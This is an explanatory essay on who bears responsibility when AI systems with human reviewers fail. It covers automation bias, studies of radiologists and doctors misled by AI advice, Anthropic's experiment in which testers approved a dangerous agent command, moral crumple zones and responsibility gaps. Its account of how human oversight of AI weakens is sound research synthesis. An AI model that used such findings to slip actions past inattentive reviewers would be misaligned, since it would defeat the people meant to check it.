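# Who is responsible when an AI system with a human in the loop fails

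## What is a human in the loop, and who are the parties to a failure?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct an automated system's output, or answer its query, before the system acts or the output takes effect. Such a system is semi-automated, meaning that a machine does part of the task and a person does, checks or supervises the rest. Hospitals, armies and government offices use these systems, and lawmakers often require them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty United States government policies require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. When such a system harms someone, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the company that built it, the organisation that used it or the person who checked it.

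In an invented example, a benefits office buys software that reads applications for housing support and recommends which ones to refuse. A clerk has to approve each refusal before the office sends the letter. She handles 150 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. One morning the software mistakes a single back payment of wages for a monthly salary and recommends refusing a woman who is entitled to support. The clerk's screen shows the words "income above limit" and a button marked Approve, which she presses. The office writes to the woman that a member of staff has reviewed her claim. She cannot pay her rent and loses her flat.

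The company that built the software is the vendor (EU law calls it the provider). It chose the data, set the threshold at which the software recommends a refusal, and designed the clerk's screen. The benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It chose which claims to run through the software, how many files each clerk gets, and whether a clerk who disagrees with a recommendation has to justify herself to a manager. The clerk is the reviewer, and she controls only whether this refusal goes out. When a system acts over time, as a self-driving car does, the person who supervises or assists it is the operator. The woman who lost her flat could send in documents and appeal, but by then the harm had begun. A regulator sets the terms on which vendors may sell such software and offices may use it, but never sees her file.

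The software is not on this list, for the usual reasons given in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and an AI system cannot choose to act differently. Although it can cause harm, it cannot have obligations to anyone. The vendor and the office can, so they count as parties in their own right, alongside the people who work there.

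### What the person in the loop does

The benefits office could have given its clerk a different job, and she would then have been able to prevent different things.

| The person's job | In the benefits office | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | She signs off every refusal | No letter goes out |
| Monitoring and intervening | The software sends refusals by itself; she watches a list and can stop one | The letter goes out |
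| Answering when the machine asks | The software settles clear claims and sends her a question when it cannot classify a payment | The claim waits |
| Reviewing afterwards | She checks a sample of last month's refusals | The letter has already gone |

The last column resembles the test that Baum and Laux (2026) use to define the loop in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is "in" the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without her. She is "on" the loop, like a switch, if the process finishes by default but she can prevent, change or override the result. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts once a human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux argue that the scale misses a difference in kind between these two levels. If the clerk falls asleep, for example, all refusals stop under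 the approval rule but go through under the veto rule.

Baum and Laux also count reviewing afterwards as being "on" the loop, although the reviewer can only improve future decisions. They distinguish it from real-time monitoring by whether the person can still stop a decision before it takes effect, not by how much time has passed. If the office held its letters until a check every Friday, the clerk could still stop one, so they would class her with the people who monitor in real time.

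Responding to the system's queries is the job that varies most. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models it on the oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and consult an outside source, in this case a person. The paper calls a query "real" only if different answers would lead to different outputs. In its example of a route planner, a driver who is given a single route faces no real query and can only switch the process off. A driver who picks from several routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient) faces one real query, at the end. A driver who types that she wants to visit her sibling, and then answers questions about when she is travelling and what she has to bring, shapes the calculation as it runs and may end up with advice to take the train.

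The two schemes disagree about the benefits clerk. Baum and Laux would put her firmly in the loop, because no refusal goes out without her approval. But if she can only approve or block a refusal, she is like the driver with one route, which Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. Both descriptions seem right to me, because she can stop the output but cannot otherwise change it.

(Correction: the last sentence above should read "Both descriptions are accurate: she has full power to stop the output and no power to shape it.")

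People are "out of" the loop when the system runs without their input and they have no way to intervene, as when refusals go out overnight and nobody can stop one. Some writers also describe managers who set the aims and review the totals as "over" the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the weakness of each kind of oversight: people who approve decisions start rubber-stamping them when the volume is high, people who monitor the system become less vigilant over time, and managers who review totals notice harm to individuals late.

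Usage is looser than these definitions. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a single, particular decision as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the human supplies training data. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, now ask that user for permission as they work, so the customer is also the overseer.

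Correcting mistakes is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a person in the loop. The person may also take over in a breakdown, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, carry the liability, show that somebody has done something, slow the system down, preserve a job, or link the system to its users. A clerk needs the payment records to catch errors, but she can carry liability just by signing.

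Who is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car between floors, no human is involved, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. In the benefits case, a loop drawn around the click contains only the clerk, while one drawn around the refusal also includes the engineer who set the threshold and the manager who set the quota. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. The clerk works on single outputs in real time. An engineer who notices that refusals have doubled and retrains the software works on the system as a whole, and a compliance officer enforces the rules that bind the office.

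### Five things "responsible" can mean

Someone who asks who was responsible for the woman losing her flat may want to know who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it, who deserves blame, who owes her an explanation, or who owes her money. Porter and colleagues build a similar list from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causing the harm is the broadest of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The software's misreading, the clerk's click and the office's decision to buy the software all qualify. Nearly everyone involved is a cause in this sense, so causation alone cannot settle much about who is responsible.

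A duty to prevent harm comes with a role, and an employer can assign that duty badly. Porter and colleagues ask whether the duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and fits with the person's other duties. The clerk's duty to check every refusal fails the last test if checking properly would make her miss her quota.

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), I drive into your parked car. You can expect me to explain myself before you know whether I was at fault. If I swerved to avoid a child, my explanation clears me, but I still owed it to you. Accountability covers both this duty to explain a decision and the duty to face consequences for it. The benefits office can owe the woman an explanation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

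Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A party can also be liable without being to blame. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for harm it did not help cause. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake.

### Control, knowledge and the clerk

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates both with a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase. If a running child pushed him into it, he lacked control. If the owner had just put it behind a door that the visitor then opened, he did not know it was there and nobody could have expected him to. He is not to blame in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds freedom to choose: people tend to excuse someone who was forced by others to act.

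The clerk had some control, since she could have held back the refusal. But if reading a payment record takes ten minutes, she could have checked any one file, but not all of them. Nothing on her screen showed her which one to check.

If the screen had labelled the payment "arrears", the clerk could have been expected to notice, and the case for blaming her would be much stronger. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, might explain her lapse without excusing it. Suppose instead that the vendor had warned the office about back payments but a manager never told the clerks. The manager would then have known about the problem, while the clerk, like the visitor opening the door, would not.

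Crootof and colleagues offer a finer test, under which a person may fairly carry responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The clerk had the power and perhaps the judgment, but she lacked the information and the time, and her employer decided how much time she got. A driver whose steering fails is still to blame if he neglected to maintain the car. Similarly, an office that allows three minutes a file has a weak excuse if it says its staff were too busy to check.

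Control and knowledge may also belong to different people. The vendor's engineers might know about the fault but not about this woman, while the manager sets the pace and never opens a file. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Some fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, that a person becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

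The benefits office example raises three questions that also arise in real failures. The first is how courts, employers and the public divide responsibility among the vendor, the deployer and the person who did the checking. The second is when that person's presence hides who had control, so that a click looks like a decision even though a threshold and a quota had largely settled the outcome. The third is how people react when they learn that a promised check was not real, as the woman might if she found out that the member of staff who reviewed her claim had three minutes and a one-line reason.

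## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

How much blame a reviewer deserves for approving a wrong output depends partly on whether she was careless or had a job that few people could do well. Many oversight rules assume that a person who checks a machine will catch its errors. The researcher Ben Green has criticised this assumption, and psychologists were testing it in control rooms and cockpits decades before today's AI.

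### Why checking a machine is hard

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, describes the basic problem. Engineers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes the operator worse at both tasks. Even a motivated person's attention drops after about half an hour of watching for a rare event. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand also loses the skill to do it, although a breakdown demands more skill than usual. And if the engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check those decisions by working them out herself and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

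Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only supervise a system are slow to take over when it fails because they have lost track of what is going on. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, volunteers made navigation decisions with help from a computer program that then broke down. Volunteers who had left more of the deciding to the program understood less of the situation and took longer to decide alone.

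The clerk who approves benefit refusals could also become less careful. In her first week she reads every payment record. But the software is almost always right, so her reading almost never changes anything, and after a while she reads less.

Her skill then fades. She used to assess claims from scratch and knew what a back payment of wages looks like, but she has not assessed a claim that way for a year. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes some evidence that this happens to experts, from a study of colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that points out adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The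 researchers compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so a change in the patients might explain some of the drop.

The clerk also sees the software's answer before she forms her own. She opens the file with "income above limit" in mind, looks for income and finds it. Psychologists call this anchoring. It contributes to automation bias, which can make people follow wrong advice and overlook whatever the machine did not flag.

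Researchers have measured both effects in people who read mammograms. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient's health depended on the answers.

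The other experiment tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without it, but 39% when its prompts were on screen. The sample is small and the researchers deliberately filled it with errors, but the result matters for anyone who relies on a reviewer to catch an AI's errors, because the absence of a prompt can also mislead the reviewer.

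Time pressure makes all of this worse, because the clerk can approve a refusal by pressing one button, while every disagreement puts her further behind her quota.

Finally, the reviewer sees only what the software shows her, one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor at the bedside could recognize a single false alert but not how often the program failed across all patients. Sánchez treats this as a different kind of failure from automation bias, because the doctor could not have discovered it by examining any one patient more carefully.

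### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day. The machine gets 20 of them (2%) wrong, and she catches 12 of those errors (60%) and misses 8. Even if she never takes a break, she has under 29 seconds per output.

Suppose that the vendor then improves the machine until it gets only 0.1% wrong.

| | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.1% of outputs wrong |
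|---|---|---|
| Machine errors per day | 20 | 1 |
| Errors she catches, at 60% | 12 a day | 3 in a five-day week |
| Errors that get through | 8 a day | 2 in a five-day week |
| Correct outputs for each wrong one | 49 | 999 |
| Time per case | 28.8 seconds | 28.8 seconds |

The people affected are much better off, since they now suffer two errors a week instead of forty. But the reviewer now reads about a thousand cases to find one error, and Bainbridge thought people could not keep up that kind of watching. If her catch rate drops to 20%, she stops one error a week. Her employer will find the change hard to notice, because a month's work contains only about 20 errors and somebody would have to find the ones she missed to work out her catch rate.

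Her own mistakes also start to matter more. Suppose she wrongly blocks 1% of the correct outputs, or about ten a day. With the old machine, she stopped 12 errors a day and caused ten. With the new one, she still causes ten but stops fewer than one. If *e* is the share of outputs that the machine gets wrong, she stops as many errors as she causes when 0.6*e* = 0.01(1 − *e*), or when *e* is about 1.6%. Below that error rate, she causes more errors than she stops.

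This simple count gives all errors equal weight, but they often differ in severity. Delaying a correct refusal by a day does the benefits office very little harm, while a wrong refusal can make someone lose her home. A reviewer who makes ten minor mistakes but prevents one terrible one may still be worth having.

### A trial with a failing machine

In the worked example, the machine's error rate stays the same from day to day. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a machine gets worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In their trial, 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

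In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

In the first stage, the doctors classified 81% of the sounds correctly. They would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. In the second and third stages, they did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors. But they did worse than doctors who listened without the AI. In the last stage, when every recommendation was wrong, they scored 58%.

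Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

Half of the participants had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their diagnosis. The researchers expected this to prevent anchoring, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last stage, the group that judged first scored 52%, about chance level, while the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The first group's initial diagnoses had not become significantly less accurate during the trial, so some of these doctors had the right answer and gave it up when the AI disagreed.

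Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have blamed their own hearing when they disagreed with it. If that is right, a vendor's accuracy figure can weaken the check meant to protect patients when the figure no longer holds.

The trial has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. The participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine and no other tests to consult. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and an intermittent fault might be harder to spot. The last stage is also difficult to interpret because the mismatched pictures may themselves have confused the doctors. However, the AI also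 made the doctors less accurate in the second and third stages, which do not have that problem.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases and could consult a chatbot. The researchers planted serious errors in the chatbot's advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen group, and that group reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

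### Approving the same thing all day

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read an AI agent's requests for permission to run commands. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent, and at some point in each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

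Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Data from the agent's real users support the same conclusion, but less clearly. These users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. However, they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. They may examine plans more carefully because plans come up less often and matter more, although people also reject plans for reasons of taste.

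Headlines in June 2026 attributed a similar position to Amazon. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* traces the statement to an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gave to the technology site The Register. Brandwine made the milder claim that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes him more fully on people who repeatedly approve agents' actions. He said they start out doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

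Brandwine gives no measurements in these accounts. He argues by analogy with hospital wards, where a new nurse runs to every alarm at first but stops after weeks of false ones. Amazon prefers to record which agent acted on whose behalf and to hold the person who deployed the agent responsible for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and that its customers could run many more of them if nobody had to approve each step. Anthropic's experiment gives Brandwine's remark some support, but both companies gain if customers stop asking for human approval.

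### When people and machines do well together

The best evidence on the other side comes from a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Half the women, chosen at random, had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, radiologists worked with an AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

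In this trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious spots on the image. The radiologists could therefore spend more of their time on the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and they could check a mark by looking at the spot.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two more trials. In one, an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The other took place in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, and the detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI support. The review advises against averaging the three trials' results because they tested different arrangements.

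These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists, because an AI can make screening safer overall while making radiologists less likely to catch its errors. The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists and AI did across all the women, and the AI was presumably right about most of them. The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI should care about the overall result. But when a patient sues over a missed cancer, the AI may well have missed it too, and the British readers did worse with AI than without it in such cases.

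*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers tasks beyond breast screening. It combines the results of 106 experiments that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

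Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The agreement between the two analyses is still notable because they share almost no studies. Both found very large differences between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace.

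In the 2024 analysis, much depended on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
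| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and a person made the final decision in each. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI. People who could barely spot fake reviews also could not tell when the AI was wrong about one.

This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations often buy software that does a job better than their staff. If the same staff then have to catch its errors, they are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. A reviewer who is worse at the task overall can still be useful if she has information the machine lacks. The benefits clerk, for example, could phone the employer and ask what the payment was for.

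How hard an answer is to check probably also matters. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not tell when to accept its advice, because checking a whole diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. A radiologist checking a mark on a mammogram only has to look at the spot. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the heart-sound trial suggests that it is incomplete, because doctors in that trial could replay each recording as often as they liked and still accepted many wrong recommendations.

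Reviewers may also need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* divides the studies in the 2024 analysis by whether they gave participants this feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with it. When the AI explained its advice, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone if people also got feedback, and did worse than the better of the two if they did not. An explanation may only make advice more convincing unless people have learned from experience when the AI tends to be wrong. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them might explain the result. In the benefits office, feedback would mean telling the clerk which of her refusals an appeal later overturned.

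In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled a different part of the task. This too is a correlation, but dividing the task avoids one weakness of ordinary review, in which the machine makes a complete decision and a person must then decide whether to redo it.

The reviewer controls very few of these conditions because her employer and the vendor set most of them. Schlicker and colleagues add that hospitals and AI developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice that a system is failing, because they can track its results across many patients.

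## Why does blame settle on the person nearest the failure?

After an accident, people often blame whoever was at the controls, even when that person had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, and the machine keeps its good reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it, according to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), whose two main examples involve older kinds of automation.

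### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out. The backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

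The operators had no gauge that showed the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had not designed the control room, and their instruments gave misleading readings. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose to keep the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

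Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story also led with the operators and mentioned the control room's design only at the end. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems, and one of its main recommendations was to design controls around the people who use them. But it also wrote in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". The managers and designers were human too, but Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error.

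### Air France 447

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus, whose computers normally override any pilot action that would cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots flew it without stall protection. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. He needed to push the nose down to recover.

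The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to notice and correct. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

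Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training and response. American news reports led with the pilots. CNN quoted the investigators on a loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned the known sensor fault only in the second half of its story.

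Elish attributes this blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned by that standard, and no certificate covered how well the pilots and the automation worked together, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

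This example fits the idea less neatly than Three Mile Island. Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so blaming them in part seems reasonable. Her argument only requires that they got more than their share of the blame. She chose the two accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. She writes about public opinion, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

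### An accident where people blamed the machine

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software fault made the machine deliver a dose while the screen showed that it had not, so the technician would give the dose again. A *New York Times* headline blamed the overdoses on a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

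Her comparison suggests several reasons for the difference. The public heard about the Therac-25 nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island, reporters needed a cause within days. The only sign of trouble the Therac-25 technicians had was patients saying they were in pain, whereas the plant operators and the pilots had alarms going off. The Therac-25's software had also plainly malfunctioned, while the automation in the other two accidents had mostly done what its designers intended.

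On this account, the clerk who approved the wrong refusal of housing support is highly exposed to blame. The office knows at once that she approved it, and she could have checked the payment record. And if the vendor promised software that is right 98% of the time, one wrong recommendation doesn't count as a malfunction.

### Old disasters and new software

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI failures with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and other disasters. Its title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book which argued that carmakers blamed reckless drivers for deaths that safer cars could have prevented. The paper argues that a good AUC, a common score for a model's performance, makes a model look safe without showing what will happen when people use it under pressure.

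Kroll and colleagues list six recurring failings. Organisations underestimate risks, reward people for ignoring them, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave operators and users to take responsibility. Boeing, for example, was under commercial pressure when it added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX. It told regulators that the subsystem had worked well on a military aircraft but did not tell pilots about important differences, and two crashes followed.

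Their examples from AI include a program that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Because American health care spends less on Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. A nurse following the program's advice about one patient would have had almost no chance of noticing the problem.

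Kroll and colleagues compared only disasters. Many organisations rush and discourage bad news without ever having a serious accident, so the comparison cannot show how much each failing raises the risk. It is stronger evidence about blame, because in case after case somebody in the organisation knew about the hazard beforehand and people still blamed the operators afterwards.

A century ago, factory owners and machine designers similarly blamed misuse when machines injured workers. Engineers eventually began to build machines with guards that kept the machine from running until the worker had taken any necessary safety steps.

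### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

A law that requires human oversight can also push blame towards the reviewer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. His argument has four steps:

1. The policies assume that a person who oversees an algorithm can correct its mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
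3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place, while making it seem safe enough to use.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the agency can point to the person who was supposed to stop it.

One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, who objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of a risk score whose workings he could not examine. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Another is a program that estimates how likely unemployed Austrians are to find work, which the employment service presented as a "second opinion" for its staff. In both cases, a person's freedom to disagree made the tool easier to defend, although nobody had shown that people would disagree when they should. Green also cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after face-recognition software produced a false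 match. The police chief blamed poor detective work for the arrest.

The second step is the easiest to attack. People who know a subject well can correct a machine, as they did with the bird photographs, so the argument works only against human checks that nobody has tested. Green's proposal allows for this by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could reject it. This would move the main decision from the clerk to the people who choose the software.

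### "A human makes the final decision"

Suppose the woman who lost her flat complains. The benefits office replies that its software only makes recommendations and that a human makes the final decision. This is true, but it turns a complaint about the software into a question about the clerk, who now has to explain why she approved the refusal. The vendor can give the same reply, and neither the office nor the vendor has to mention the threshold or the three minutes per file.

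Kroll and colleagues describe the same thing happening in a hospital. A chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take, and people blame the nurse whose job is to check the chatbot. The hospital had relied on her professional judgment instead of investigating whether the chatbot was suitable.

The same sentence can also leave nobody to blame. Suppose the office will not say which clerk handled the case. The clerks say they follow software their employer approved, their manager says they are free to reject any recommendation, and the vendor's engineers say the office tested the software before buying it. All of this may be true, and the woman has still not found anyone who will answer for the refusal. This is the problem of many hands, in which each person's share in the harm seems too small to deserve the blame.

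Which of the two happens probably depends largely on the records. The office's system stores the clerk's name and the time of her click, so an investigator who starts with the records will find her first. It may store nothing about the meeting where the engineers chose the threshold. Kroll and colleagues note that programmers' tools automatically save every version of the code, but that teams record their reasons for changing a system's goals haphazardly, if at all.

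Similar problems could arise in rescue work. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) reviews the ethics of drone swarms that help emergency services search disaster areas. Longo warns that the people who supervise a swarm may keep formal responsibility for it while losing any practical way to interrupt or disagree with it.

### When nobody deserves the blame

Other philosophers worry about cases in which people could not fairly blame anyone. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would create such cases. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can predict what a learning machine will do once experience has changed it, so it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility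 gap.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied this to war. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns can go beyond anything they wrote. In that case, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

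The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, much like an officer who orders long-range artillery to fire. But the more freely the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less control the officer has over whom it kills. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because they would wrong either the victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or the officer, if the officer is blamed.

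Sparrow thought human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire. If the icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the death. Similarly, the clerk sees only the words "income above limit".

The same case can have both a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, and a moral crumple zone, in which the operator gets it anyway. Victims and the public may still want someone to blame, and the operator is the easiest person to find.

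### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several problems. It also points out that large bureaucracies and companies created responsibility gaps long before machines could learn.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car with automated driving crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
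| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnosis made with AI came out as it did |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made errors in welfare cases |
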